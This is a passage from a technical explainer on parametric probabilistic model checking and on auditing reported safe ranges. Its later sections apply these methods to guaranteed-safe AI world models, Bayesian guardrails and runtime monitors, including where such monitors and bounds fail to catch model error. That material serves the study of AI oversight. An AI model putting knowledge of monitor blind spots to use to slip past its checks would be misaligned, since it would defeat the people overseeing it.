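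(2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + m).

Here m is the number of coefficients plus one. For ε = η = 0.05 and two parameters, a linear fit needs 280 draws and a quadratic fit needs 400. Unlike the simple count, this method needs more draws as parameters are added. With the drone's 900 parameters, a linear fit would need about 36,000 draws and a quadratic fit about 16 million.

Chi and colleagues illustrate the method with a cloud service that recovers from failed requests. One parameter, p, is the reliability of admitting a request and ranges from 0.2 to 0.9. The other, q, is the chance that a local repair works and ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. If the service always tries a local repair, a linear fit to the probability of recovery is

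−0.375 + 0.821p + 0.599q, with λ = 0.090.

A quadratic fit reduces λ to 0.034. The linear fit is highest at p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, where it gives 0.843. Adding the linear fit's λ gives an upper bound of 0.933 on the probability for all but 5% of the distribution. Running the model checker at that corner gives the true value, 0.859. A rough fit can help find a dangerous point even if its error margin is too wide to determine whether the guarantee holds.

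The simplest fit is a constant equal to the highest value among the draws. In the same example, the highest value among 200 draws was 0.856. If the limit had been 0.857, every draw would have passed, even though the corner violates that limit.

To find extremes more reliably, Chi and colleagues add a search algorithm called DIRECT ("dividing rectangles"). It evaluates a function at the centre of each box and splits the most promising boxes into thirds. A box is promising if its centre has an extreme value or if it is large enough that it might contain one elsewhere. The search can run on the fitted polynomial, which is quick to evaluate, or on the model itself.

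In their test on 2,997 benchmarks, the fit was only a constant and DIRECT searched the models themselves. Random sampling finished on 1,979 benchmarks within the limits of ten minutes and 15 gigabytes, and standard DIRECT finished on 1,380. Both finished on 1,339, and on 1,127 of these DIRECT found a more extreme value than any random draw. The differences were mostly small, averaging 0.005 for probabilities. Still, the highest value in a random sample is usually a little below the true maximum, so a search is also needed when the safety threshold is close to that sampled value.

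A search on the polynomial may also miss the worst value, because the PAC guarantee allows the fit to be badly wrong on a fraction ε of the distribution, and the worst value may lie there. Chi and colleagues can bound the distance to the true optimum only if they assume that the fit is accurate at that optimum. The bound also requires a limit on how steeply the polynomial changes.

### Testing several requirements at once

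Engineers often have several requirements for the same system, and one random draw can reveal violations of more than one. Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, calculate how many draws a tester needs. If one draw reveals a violation of requirement j with probability aⱼ, then k draws all miss it with probability (1 − aⱼ)^k. The expected number of violated requirements that remain undiscovered is the sum

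Σ (1 − aⱼ)^k.

The formula holds however much the violations overlap. If the sum is 0.1, the chance of missing at least one violated requirement is at most 10%.

A version of the retransmission protocol had two requirements, one on the chance that the receiver gets nothing and one on the number of steps. Each draw had a probability of at least 0.307 of revealing a violation of the first and at least 0.257 of revealing a violation of the second. The expected number of undiscovered violations is at most 0.106 after nine draws and at most 0.077 after ten, so ten draws are enough for a target of 0.1.

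To save time, the method first fits a polynomial for each requirement and shifts it by its error margin in the unsafe direction. The tester runs the model checker only when the shifted polynomial predicts a violation. For the protocol, this reduced exact checks from 1,280 to 137.

The fits in the experiments had no PAC guarantee, because Chi and colleagues changed the optimisation problem to avoid overfitting. They instead tested the predictions on 256 new draws. The polynomials missed no violations for 27 of the 28 requirements across ten families of models, so missed violations make up at most 3.1% of the distribution for each of these requirements. The polynomials missed one violation of the remaining requirement, which raises its limit to 4.1%. These limits and those on the aⱼ all hold at once with 97.5% confidence.

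Reaching the target of 0.1 took 9 to 13 draws in every family, but violations occurred in 34% to 45% of the draws in these tests. A single requirement that fails for one draw in a thousand would need about 2,300 draws. The certificate measures how thoroughly someone has looked for violations of a known size, so it is not evidence that a system is safe when no violations have been found.

### Learning the distribution from data

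Bayesian updating is one way to get a distribution for the parameters. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes the values that are plausible before any tests, and updates it with the test results. For a channel's reliability, a convenient prior is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which is uniform when a = b = 1. After s messages arrive and f are lost, the distribution becomes Beta(a + s, b + f).

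Suppose again that 45 of 50 test messages arrived on channel K and 900 of 1,000 on channel L. With uniform priors, the updated distributions are Beta(46, 6) and Beta(901, 101). The protocol's guarantee P(error) ≤ 0.01 fails when pK·pL is below 0.6533. Under these distributions, the probability of that is about 0.2%, but the 95% confidence range for pK extended down to 0.708, low enough to break the guarantee. Both results are correct. The range includes every value the data do not rule out, while the Bayesian calculation also accounts for how unlikely the lowest of those values are.

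The Bayesian figure depends on the prior, especially when data are scarce. With Beta(5, 5) as the prior for channel K, which is equivalent to having seen four more arrivals and four more losses, the probability that the guarantee fails rises to about 2%. An analyst who reports such a figure should therefore show it for several reasonable priors.

Bayesian methods can also help to choose parameter values. Badings and colleagues mention that Bortolussi and Silvetti use them to find values for which a continuous-time chain satisfies a property. They also mention a method by Arming and colleagues for controllers that cannot observe the parameters and must learn them while running, although the resulting problem is harder to solve.

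### When to sample and when to verify a region

Jansen and colleagues explain that an ordinary parametric model does not treat any parameter value as more likely than another. Region verification covers all the values. A PAC guarantee covers only most of a distribution, so it does not establish that any particular untested value is safe.

This matters less when the parameters vary from one use to the next. Weather changes daily, so "at least 90.6% of days" describes what an operator will experience. But a channel with one fixed, unknown reliability either meets its guarantee or does not. A distribution over that reliability expresses someone's uncertainty, so a 1% unsafe fraction means a 1% chance that the guarantee is false for every run of the system.

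Sampling is a good choice when there are too many parameters for region verification and the analyst has data about how they vary together. Region verification is better when nobody can justify a distribution over the parameters, when an attacker may choose their values, or when even a small unsafe region would be unacceptable. If region verification is too slow in such a case, random sampling can still find counterexamples, but passing samples should not be treated as proof of safety.

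An analyst could also combine the two methods by drawing the 900 weather parameters at random and, for each draw, using lifting to check a box of values for two poorly known sensor error rates. A draw would pass only if lifting proved the whole box safe. If 688 draws all passed, the analyst could claim with 99.9% confidence that in at least 99% of weather conditions, the guarantee holds for every pair of error rates in the box.

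## Auditing a reported safe range

A claim such as "safe for all values in this box" can be based on a proof, a few test points or a statistical sample, and may be worded the same way in each case. Anyone relying on the claim should first find out which of these it is based on, because most of the later checks only make sense for a proof.

### Was the box proved or tested?

A sample size or confidence level in the report is a clear sign of sampling, and the claim then covers most of a distribution, not every value in the box. PRISM's truth values for regions also rest only on tests, described earlier, at a region's edges and at five random points by default. This is harder to recognise because the output pairs each box with a truth value and the PRISM manual describes parametric results as exact. That description is correct only for the formulas, which PRISM computes without rounding errors.

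Such a test can go wrong even in a system with one parameter. Suppose a system flips the same biased coin twice, with probability p of heads each time. The bad event is heads followed by tails, which has probability p(1 − p). The reported safe range for p is 0.1 to 0.9, and the guarantee is that the bad event has probability at most 0.24. That probability is only 0.09 at both ends of the range, but it exceeds 0.24 whenever p is between 0.4 and 0.6. These unsafe values make up a quarter of the range, so a test of five uniformly random points has a 0.75⁵, or about 24%, chance of missing them all and wrongly reporting the whole range as safe.

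Testing more random points makes a missed violation less likely but does not rule it out. If the limit is 0.2499, the guarantee fails only for values between 0.49 and 0.51, and five random points all miss that interval 88% of the time. With 100 points, which a user can request with the option `-paramrandompoints`, this still happens 8% of the time. The violation in this example is tiny, but the test does not limit how large a missed violation can be.

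PRISM's developers don't list region checking among the main changes in version 4.11, released on 9 October 2026. An auditor should therefore assume that the method is the same, or run the coin example several times on the installed version. If even one run reports the whole range as safe, the method hasn't changed.

The remedy is to compute the formula with PRISM and then prove a bound on it. For the coin, the derivative 1 − 2p is zero at p = 1/2, so the highest probability is 0.25 and the guarantee is false.

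### What does a negative answer mean?

"False" means different things in different reports. Junges and colleagues define region verification as false if at least one value violates the guarantee, but their lifting algorithm returns "false" only if it has shown that every value does, and otherwise "unknown". Storm prints "Formula is not satisfied by all parameter instantiations", which could mean either.

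Lifting may also give a negative answer only because its bound is too coarse, since it lets the same parameter take different values in different states. This happened with the limit of 0.7 for the earlier chain with states s1 and s2.

The auditor should therefore ask for a concrete counterexample, which assigns one number to each parameter. The worst policy of the lifted model does not qualify if it gives the same parameter different values at different states, such as y = 0.4 at s1 and y = 0.7 at s2. A genuine counterexample lies inside the parameter box, and an ordinary model checker can confirm it by solving the resulting Markov chain.

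Storm's message doesn't include a parameter value that violates the property. The documentation suggests searching for one in feasibility mode, which requires the user to negate the property, for example from P(error) ≤ 0.99 to P(error) > 0.99. If the search finds nothing, it remains unknown whether the property holds throughout the box.

Storm can help explain a counterexample. A single run of the system is rarely enough to explain the violation, because many runs may contribute to the probability of the bad event. Hensel and colleagues describe a feature that finds the smallest part of the model's source code that violates the guarantee on its own.

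### Can the arithmetic be trusted?

Lifting proves a box safe only if the model checker computes a correct upper bound for the lifted MDP. Many tools use value iteration, which starts with the value 1 at the bad states and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly recalculates each state's value from those of its successors. After n rounds, a state's value is the highest probability of reaching a bad state within n steps. The values rise towards the true probabilities, and the tool usually stops when a round changes them by less than a small amount such as 0.000001.

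The computed value can change very little between rounds while still being far from the true answer. Suppose that in each step a system fails with probability 0.0000001, becomes permanently safe with the same probability, and otherwise stays as it is. Failure and safety are equally likely, so the true probability of failure is 1/2. But the first round raises the value from 0 to only 0.0000001, a small enough change for the program to stop. If the program tests the relative change instead, it runs for about 900,000 rounds and stops at about 0.083. Both results would wrongly satisfy a guarantee that the probability of failure is at most 0.1.

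PRISM has made this mistake. Mathur, Bauer and colleagues, in *Exact Quantitative Probabilistic Model Checking Through Rational Search*, cite a chain in which the true probability is 1/2, but PRISM reported 0.000977 under the absolute stopping rule and 0.198 under the relative one. Underestimating the probability of a bad event makes the system look safer than it is, whereas underestimating the probability of a good event would at worst cause a false alarm.

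Interval iteration adds a second sequence of values, which starts at 1 and falls, so the true probability always lies between the two sequences. The program stops when the gap is small enough, and the auditor compares the upper value with the limit. In the example, reaching a gap of 0.000001 takes about 69 million rounds. If the model is an MDP, the program first has to simplify the parts where a policy could keep the system forever, so that the upper values converge.

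PRISM has offered interval iteration since version 4.4, released in July 2017, so older versions can't have used it. Speed is rarely a good reason to avoid such a method. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reports that *sound value iteration*, a related technique that also bounds its error, was competitive with ordinary value iteration in tests on 130 model and property instances.

These methods still leave rounding errors, because most implementations use floating-point numbers, which cannot represent even 1/10 exactly. The errors are usually tiny, but they matter if the result is very close to the limit. In a 14-sensor example from Mathur and colleagues, PRISM first has to find the states where the probability of a particular failure is at most 1/2. PRISM misclassified the states where it is exactly 1/2, so the final result was 0.710 instead of 0.928 with both value iteration and interval iteration.

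Exact rational arithmetic removes rounding errors by storing every number as a fraction. The fractions can become very long, and *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) describes the cost as high enough to limit the approach to relatively small MDPs. Rational search, the method of Mathur and colleagues, reduces the cost by starting from an approximate answer. If value iteration has reached 0.4999998 in the example above, the program can try the nearby fraction 1/2. Writing e for the probability of failing in one step, it then checks that

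1/2 = e + (1 − 2e) · 1/2.

The equation holds, so the answer is exact. If it didn't, the program would continue with a more precise approximation.

Junges and colleagues describe a similar division of work for parameter lifting in Storm, which first analyzes a box with fast numerical methods. If the results suggest that the box is safe or unsafe, Storm repeats the analysis with rational numbers before classifying it. The repeat uses policy iteration, which solves the equations for one policy, switches to better actions where it finds any, and continues until no switch helps. Using the numerical result as the starting guess saves time.

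An auditor should check that a particular result went through this second step, because a fraction in the output does not prove it. Storm's documentation prints the error probability at pK = pL = 17/20 as

947822915828163 / 288230376151711744.

The denominator is 2⁵⁸, a sign that this is a floating-point number written as a fraction. The exact denominator is 400¹⁰, which is divisible by 5. The rounding error is negligible here because the result is only a third of the 0.01 limit, but it could matter for a result that nearly equals its limit.

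### Certificates that others can check

A certificate allows a second, much simpler program to check the result, which protects against programming mistakes in a way that exact arithmetic doesn't. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) develops certificates for ordinary MDPs, the kind of model that lifting produces.

For an upper bound on the bad event, the certificate is a list with one number per state. The checker recalculates each number from those of the successors, under every action, and accepts the list if no result is higher than the number listed. Take the chain with s1 and s2 again, with x from 0.1 to 0.8, y from 0.4 to 0.7, and the guarantee "at most 0.8". The numbers 0.79, 0.84 and 0.59 are a valid certificate:

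| State | Number | With the parameter at its lowest | With the parameter at its highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0.79 | 0.1 · 0.84 + 0.9 · 0.59 = 0.615 | 0.8 · 0.84 + 0.2 · 0.59 = 0.790 |
| s1 | 0.84 | 0.4 · 0.59 + 0.6 = 0.836 | 0.7 · 0.59 + 0.3 = 0.713 |
| s2 | 0.59 | 0.4 · 0.84 = 0.336 | 0.7 · 0.84 = 0.588 |

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The system cannot reach the bad event from any of these states in zero steps, so the numbers are high enough for that case. If they are high enough for n steps, the table shows that they are also high enough for n + 1. The probability of reaching the bad event from s0 is therefore at most 0.79 for every value in the box.

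Rounding can make a certificate invalid. The exact numbers are 47/60, 5/6 and 7/12. Rounded to 0.783, 0.833 and 0.583, they fail the check at s1, because 0.4 · 0.583 + 0.6 = 0.8332, which is greater than 0.833. The guarantee still holds, so an invalid certificate is not evidence of a violation, and neither is a negative answer from lifting.

Chatterjee and colleagues found the same problem in practice when interval iteration with ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates. It helped to round every lower value down and every upper value up, and to mix each new value with the previous one. Using either exact policy iteration or interval iteration with both changes, Storm solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances, with a limit of 15 minutes per run. Compared with an uncertified run, producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long with the exact method and 1.5 to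 4 times as long with interval iteration.

The researchers also wrote a checker and proved it correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. The checker usually needs less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. For models with more than ten million states, Storm usually ran out of time before producing a certificate. The researchers also found bugs in their new code through the certificates while adding it to Storm.

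A certificate for a lower bound, such as "the message arrives with probability at least 0.9", must also show that the target is reachable. If the system can stay in a state forever, that state's equation may hold for any number, including one that is far too high. Mathur and colleagues overlooked a similar problem in the first version of their paper, where they accepted any solution of an MDP's equations as the correct one. They later added a check on the model's graph.

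Some certificates cover several requirements at once. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) combines these certificates with witnesses, which help an engineer see why a result holds. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to requirements about behaviour that continues indefinitely, for example that a system always eventually recovers.

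A certificate proves a bound for one MDP, so an auditor still has to check that this MDP is the right one. Chatterjee and colleagues do not verify the step that builds the MDP from a model file. With lifting, the program could also make a mistake when it inserts the ends of the parameter ranges. If the tool split the box, each part has its own lifted MDP and needs its own certificate.

### Do the edges of the box meet the method's conditions?

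A correct calculation can still lead to a false claim if the box doesn't meet the method's requirements. Ordinary lifting needs a graph-preserving box that includes its boundary. Storm typically assumes the parameters are graph-preserving, so the user has to make sure they are.

If a range ends at exactly 0 or 1, the report should include a separate check of that endpoint, because a transition may disappear there. If the tool checked only a slightly smaller range, such as 0.000001 to 0.01 instead of 0 to 0.01, the report should claim only the smaller range.

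Invalid values can be hard to spot because each parameter's range may look reasonable on its own. Suppose a state has three successors, with probabilities a, b and 1 − a − b. If a and b each range from 0 to 0.6, the third probability is −0.2 when both are 0.6. The auditor should therefore add up the highest values of parameters that share a state and check that the sum doesn't exceed 1. If a corner of the box is invalid, the analyst can split the box and verify only the parts in which every value is valid.

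The box that the tool checked may also be smaller than the one in the claim. Storm's option `--regionbound 0.1` restricts every parameter to between 0.1 and 0.9, so a result with this option does not cover a channel with a reliability of 0.95. Rounding can also shrink the box. The earlier test data gave each channel a range from 0.853 to 0.947, and a box rounded to 0.86–0.94 would leave out the worst values.

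### What a report should state

The table lists what an auditor needs for these checks, using the retransmission protocol as an example. The example relies on Storm's monotonicity analysis, which confirms that P(error) falls as either reliability rises. The report should give the location as well as the size of any undecided part of a box.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Retransmission protocol with two chunks and four retransmissions of each; 135 states; model file attached |
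| Property | P(error) ≤ 0.01, where "error" means that the sender gives up |
| Parameters | pK and pL, each shared by all attempts; nominal values 0.9 |
| Region | Both from 0.85 to 0.95, ends included; based on 1,000 test messages per channel |
| Method | Monotonicity proof, then a check of the worst corner, pK = pL = 0.85, where P(error) ≈ 0.003288 |
| Arithmetic | Floating point, confirmed with the solution function |
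| Tool and version | Storm 1.8.2, with the full commands |
| Undecided share | 0% |
| Counterexamples | None in the region; the nearest one tested outside it is pK = pL = 0.8, where P(error) ≈ 0.0121 |

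## Testing a guaranteed-safe AI bound against its world model

An auditor can ask the same questions about a guaranteed-safe AI system, because its safety claim is also a number computed from a model. That model is usually harder to get right because it may have to describe weather, machinery and people, whereas the retransmission protocol involves two channels and a counter.

### The three parts of the guarantee

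Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce it:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example "the probability of harm within a year is at most 0.001".
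- The verifier produces evidence, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The AI system need not be interpretable, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs satisfy the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at level 9. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough for a high-assurance guarantee.

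If the world model is a Markov chain or an MDP, the methods in the earlier sections apply unchanged. The specification language can also be the same, since Dalrymple and colleagues suggest probabilistic computation tree logic, which PRISM supports.

Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a world model: Bayesian, where the modeller can assign probabilities to the alternatives, and Knightian, where nobody can justify such probabilities. They call handling both satisfactorily a key challenge. A region of parameter values suits Knightian uncertainty because it doesn't rank the values inside it by likelihood.

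"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" recommends using nondeterminism to model people and other very complex systems. The world model gives a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier checks the specification against every one. An MDP can represent this by letting the environment choose the actions. The paper also recommends that the model come with a description of where it applies, and that people or software be able to check its assumptions while the system runs.

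A short formula shows how model error weakens a safety guarantee. Suppose someone proves that a policy satisfies a specification over n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

### A controller with a backup

A hypothetical AI controller shows how much a small error can matter. In each hour, the controller meets a disturbance with probability d = 0.01 and mishandles it with probability m = 0.001. A backup then takes over, but it fails with probability b = 0.01. Harm occurs only if all three things happen, so its probability in one hour is dmb, or one in ten million. There are 8,760 hours in a year, which gives

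P(harm in a year) = 1 − (1 − dmb)^8760 ≈ 0.00088.

The specification allows at most 0.001, so the system passes. Setting the formula equal to 0.001 gives a maximum value for the product dmb of about 1.142 × 10⁻⁷, compared with a nominal value of 1 × 10⁻⁷. Any one of the three numbers can rise by 14% if the others stay fixed. If all three rise by the same proportion, the limit is only 4.5% each, because 1.045³ is about 1.142.

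Suppose the controller's policy is fixed and each of the world model's parameters could be up to 20% too low. With the worst combination of values in that range, the yearly probability of harm is 0.0015, so the guarantee fails.

A margin of 14% is small compared with the usual error in estimates of rare events. Suppose the engineer tests the backup separately and it fails in 1% of the tests. Showing with 95% confidence that b is no more than 14% above 0.01 takes more than 15,000 tests. Doing the same for m takes more than 150,000 disturbances. Reducing the permitted error from 14% to 4.5% multiplies these numbers by about ten.

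The original model also assumes that the two failures are independent, since it multiplies m by b, but it has no symbol for this assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues include the same condition in their own example of redundancy, in which two components that each fail with probability at most 1/n fail together with probability at most 1/n², provided that their failures are independent. A power cut, a software bug in shared code or a blinded camera could disable the controller and the backup together.

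Let c be the probability that whatever made the controller mishandle a disturbance also disables the backup. The original model in effect sets c to zero. With c included, the hourly probability of harm becomes

dm · (c + (1 − c)b).

| c | Probability of harm in a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00088 |
| 0.001 | 0.00096 |
| 0.01 | 0.0017 |
| 0.1 | 0.0095 |
| 1 | 0.084 |

Even if d, m and b are exactly right, the bound fails once c exceeds about 0.0014, which means about one controller failure in 700 also disables the backup. A ranking by proportional sensitivity would put c last, because the model sets c to zero and a 1% change leaves it at zero.

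To show with 95% confidence that c is below 0.0014, the engineer would need to observe about 2,100 controller failures, none of them a common-cause failure. The controller fails about once in 100,000 hours, or once in 11 years, so collecting that many failures from one system would take about 24,000 years. Most of the evidence would have to come from simulation, deliberately caused faults and an analysis of what the two components share.

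The (1 − ε)^n formula would be even harder to satisfy. The computed probability is only 0.00012 from the limit, so the formula allows the model at most a 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ probability of being wrong in each hour. It is this strict because it counts every model error as a violation. The parameter c describes one particular error, which matters only after the controller has failed, so it can be about 100,000 times as large. Describing where a model might be wrong can therefore make a guarantee much easier to support.

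### A distribution over world models

An engineer may find it hard to justify any particular limit on the range for c. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose an alternative. They apply Bayesian updating to a list of theories about the world, then bound the unknown true probability of harm by the highest probability of harm under any theory that remains plausible.

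Their method decides which theories are plausible as follows:

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable, given the data.
2. For each theory, add up its probability and those of all the theories ranked above it.
3. Keep the theory if its own probability is at least a fraction α of that sum.
4. Use the highest probability of harm among the theories that remain.

Let p be the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δ · p, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the list at all times and the bound holds. The proof does not require the observations to be independent.

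Suppose there are three theories about the controller, each with a prior probability of 1/3, and the data change these to the values below:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability of harm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.90 | 0.00088 |
| c = 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.00096 |
| c = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0017 |

Averaging over the theories gives 0.0009, which is within the limit. With α = 0.05, the method drops the theory c = 0.01 and returns a bound of 0.00096, so the system passes. The confidence in that result is just under 85%, because δ must exceed 0.05 / (1/3) = 0.15. With α = 0.01, the confidence rises to almost 97%, but all three theories stay on the list, so the bound rises to 0.0017 and the system fails.

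Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. The rewards depend on ten hidden bits, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the episode. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is too high. Over 10,000 episodes, a very small α made the guardrail reject almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. For actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, a large α usually made the estimate too low.

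Unlike a parameter range, the Bayesian method needs a prior, but it can discard implausible values as data accumulate, and its theories can differ in their states and transitions as well as their parameter values. Both approaches fail if they exclude the true model. For example, if c is 0.05, neither a box that ends at 0.01 nor the three theories above will give a valid bound. Bengio and colleagues require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero, and they list excessive caution and the difficulty of computing the probabilities as open problems.

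### Evidence from an aircraft that steers by camera

The closest real evidence comes from models that cover perception, control and movement together. Boeing has developed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line from a camera image. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead.

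Nobody can write down a realistic probability distribution over all possible camera images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* avoids the problem by replacing the camera and the network with a table of probabilities:

1. Divide the aircraft's possible positions into five bands across the taxiway and its headings into three groups.
2. Run the network on 11,108 images for which the true position and heading are known, and count its correct and incorrect estimates.
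3. Turn the counts into probabilities. The aircraft was pointing straight ahead in 7,035 images. The network recognised this in 67.5% of them, but estimated that the aircraft was angled left in 30.4% and right in 2.1%.
4. Combine these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft in a PRISM Markov chain.

The bad events are the aircraft moving more than 8 metres from the centre line and turning more than 35 degrees away from it. Readers can trace the effect of perception errors in the published PRISM code. When the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight ahead, the controller gives the correct command only about 61% of the time.

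The size of the table does not depend on the size of the network. With fixed probabilities, PRISM analysed 30 time steps in less than 0.1 seconds. Adding uncertainty made the analysis much harder. The model without a run-time check has 17 free parameters, and FACT, a tool that computes confidence intervals for a property, could not get beyond four time steps within two hours.

Even those intervals leave out every transition that did not appear in the data. For example, none of the 398 images taken far to the left of the line led to an estimate that the aircraft was on the right, but with only that many images, the true probability of that mistake could be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence.

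The analysis also makes assumptions similar to c = 0. It treats errors in position and heading as independent to keep the model simple. A second version adds a run-time check for patterns inside the network that often accompany bad estimates. About 82% of images pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops after ten failures in a row. The model treats these ten checks as independent, so the probability of stopping at any step is 0.179¹⁰, or about three in 100 million. But darkness or a dirty lens could make all ten images fail together, so the system could stop far more often than the model predicts, although stopping may be safe in itself.

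Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found a more serious problem when they divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They built a separate table for each condition, this time treating position and heading jointly, and analysed two periods of 20 time steps. The aircraft has a probability of at least 0.9 of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead.

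| Lighting in the two periods | Highest probability of a bad event |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled model overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half. A confidence interval on the overall accuracy would not have revealed this. Overall accuracy for heading was 70%, and with 11,108 images the sampling error is less than one percentage point. But that interval only covers the average across lighting conditions, and accuracy in the light the aircraft is operating in can differ from that average.

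Watson and colleagues caution that the probabilities come from highly simplified models and may not match those of the real system. Comparing the rows is still informative because they all use the same aircraft and controller.

An engineer can also avoid using measured probabilities. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyzes the worst case for TaxiNet, in which the network's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong, and derives conditions on the estimates that keep the aircraft safe. Watson and colleagues point out that an engineer can't use this kind of approach to determine how likely harm is when the network violates the conditions.

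### Has anyone tested a guaranteed-safe AI bound this way?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a study that uses parametric model checking to find how wrong the world model of a system described as guaranteed-safe AI can be before its safety bound fails. The individual components exist, and some recent work comes close.

*Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents ULTIMATE, a framework that verifies several connected models together. One example is a robot that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. Separate models describe how the robot picks up the coat, monitors the person, configures the monitor and carries out the dressing. The results of one model become parameters of another.

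Other parameters come from outside the models. For example, the probability that the robot picks up the coat depends on the lighting and the position of the peg, so engineers have to estimate it from experiments. ULTIMATE can combine such data with expert knowledge and uses parametric model checkers for some of its calculations. But it is mainly designed to estimate parameters and verify the connected models, not to measure how large an error the final guarantee can tolerate.

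*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that language models write world models as PRISM programs, which Storm then checks. As the agent learns, it would track how close it is to violating the specification. If it came too close, it would collect more data or refine the model. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments with this loop.

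The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that started in 2024 and is due to end in 2027. ARIA has been interested in uncertain probabilities since the programme began. Its *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024) cites work on probabilistic model checking and on designing controllers when the probabilities are uncertain.

The programme originally hoped to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that such a consensus has become less likely to arrive in time. The programme now aims to improve society's resilience through better tools for modelling and verification, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects will receive £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs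 for widely used software and hardware.

Parts of the plan would still support this kind of analysis. Ammann wants a modelling language that can represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and tools that help people find hidden assumptions. She expects that as AI systems take over theorem proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. These are goals for the programme, and none of the documents gives a margin for a particular AI system.

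### When a relevant condition is missing

One objection to testing a world model this way is that its most dangerous errors may be in its structure, like the missing lighting conditions in the pooled TaxiNet model.

A state missing from the model can break the controller's guarantee even if all the model's average probabilities are correct. Suppose 10% of disturbances happen in the dark, when both the controller and the backup are five times as likely to fail as they are on average. In the dark, m is then 0.005 and b is 0.05. In daylight, both must be a little over half their average values. Because the two components are now more likely to fail together, the yearly probability of harm rises from 0.00088 to 0.0024.

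The parameter c can represent this error even if nobody has thought of darkness, because a value of about 0.018 gives the same probability of harm. A single parameter can therefore cover many possible common causes if its range is wide enough. But it does not identify the cause, and an engineer who has not thought of any common cause is likely to choose too narrow a range.

The better solution is to add the missing state, as Watson and colleagues did, and then let the probabilities in each condition vary. Someone has to notice the condition first, and learned world models may make that harder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that a model can represent two histories as the same because they lead to the same reward, even though they differ in something that determines which action is safe.

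### When behaviour depends on history

Real components wear out, and a camera that misreads one image may well misread the next for the same reason. A Markov chain can represent this only if the modeller adds the relevant history to the state, which quickly increases the number of states. The TaxiNet model has 15 combinations of position and heading. Including the last five estimates as well would take 15⁶ states, or more than 11 million. A model checker might handle that many, but 11,108 images would be too few to estimate their probabilities.

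Ranges solve this with less computation if history only changes the probabilities within known limits. If the probability of harm in each hour is at most 1.14 × 10⁻⁷, whatever happened before, the system avoids harm for a year with probability at least (1 − 1.14 × 10⁻⁷)^8760. The guarantee then holds even if the hours are not independent.

The condition "whatever has happened before" is demanding. For instance, the upper limit for b has to hold immediately after the controller has failed, because the backup matters only then. An engineer who tests the backup on its own measures a different probability. Tests in which the controller has already failed would include common causes automatically, so c would no longer be needed as a separate parameter.

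### When the environment drifts or fights back

The TaxiNet analysis assumes that the distribution of images never changes. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should expect such changes, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. A slow drift is enough to break the controller's guarantee. If d rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.013 over the year, it averages 0.0115, and the yearly probability of harm is just over 0.001. A range for d would include this drift if it covered the whole year, but might not if it described only last year's data.

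Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitors that check the model's assumptions during operation and switch to a backup if they no longer hold. Monitors work best for frequent events. If d is 0.01, the controller should meet about 88 disturbances a year. A 14% increase in d would raise this to 100, but about one year in ten would have 100 or more even if d had not changed. An increase in m would be much harder to detect, because the controller should fail only about once in 11 years. The guarantee could be false for decades before a monitor had enough data to detect the change.

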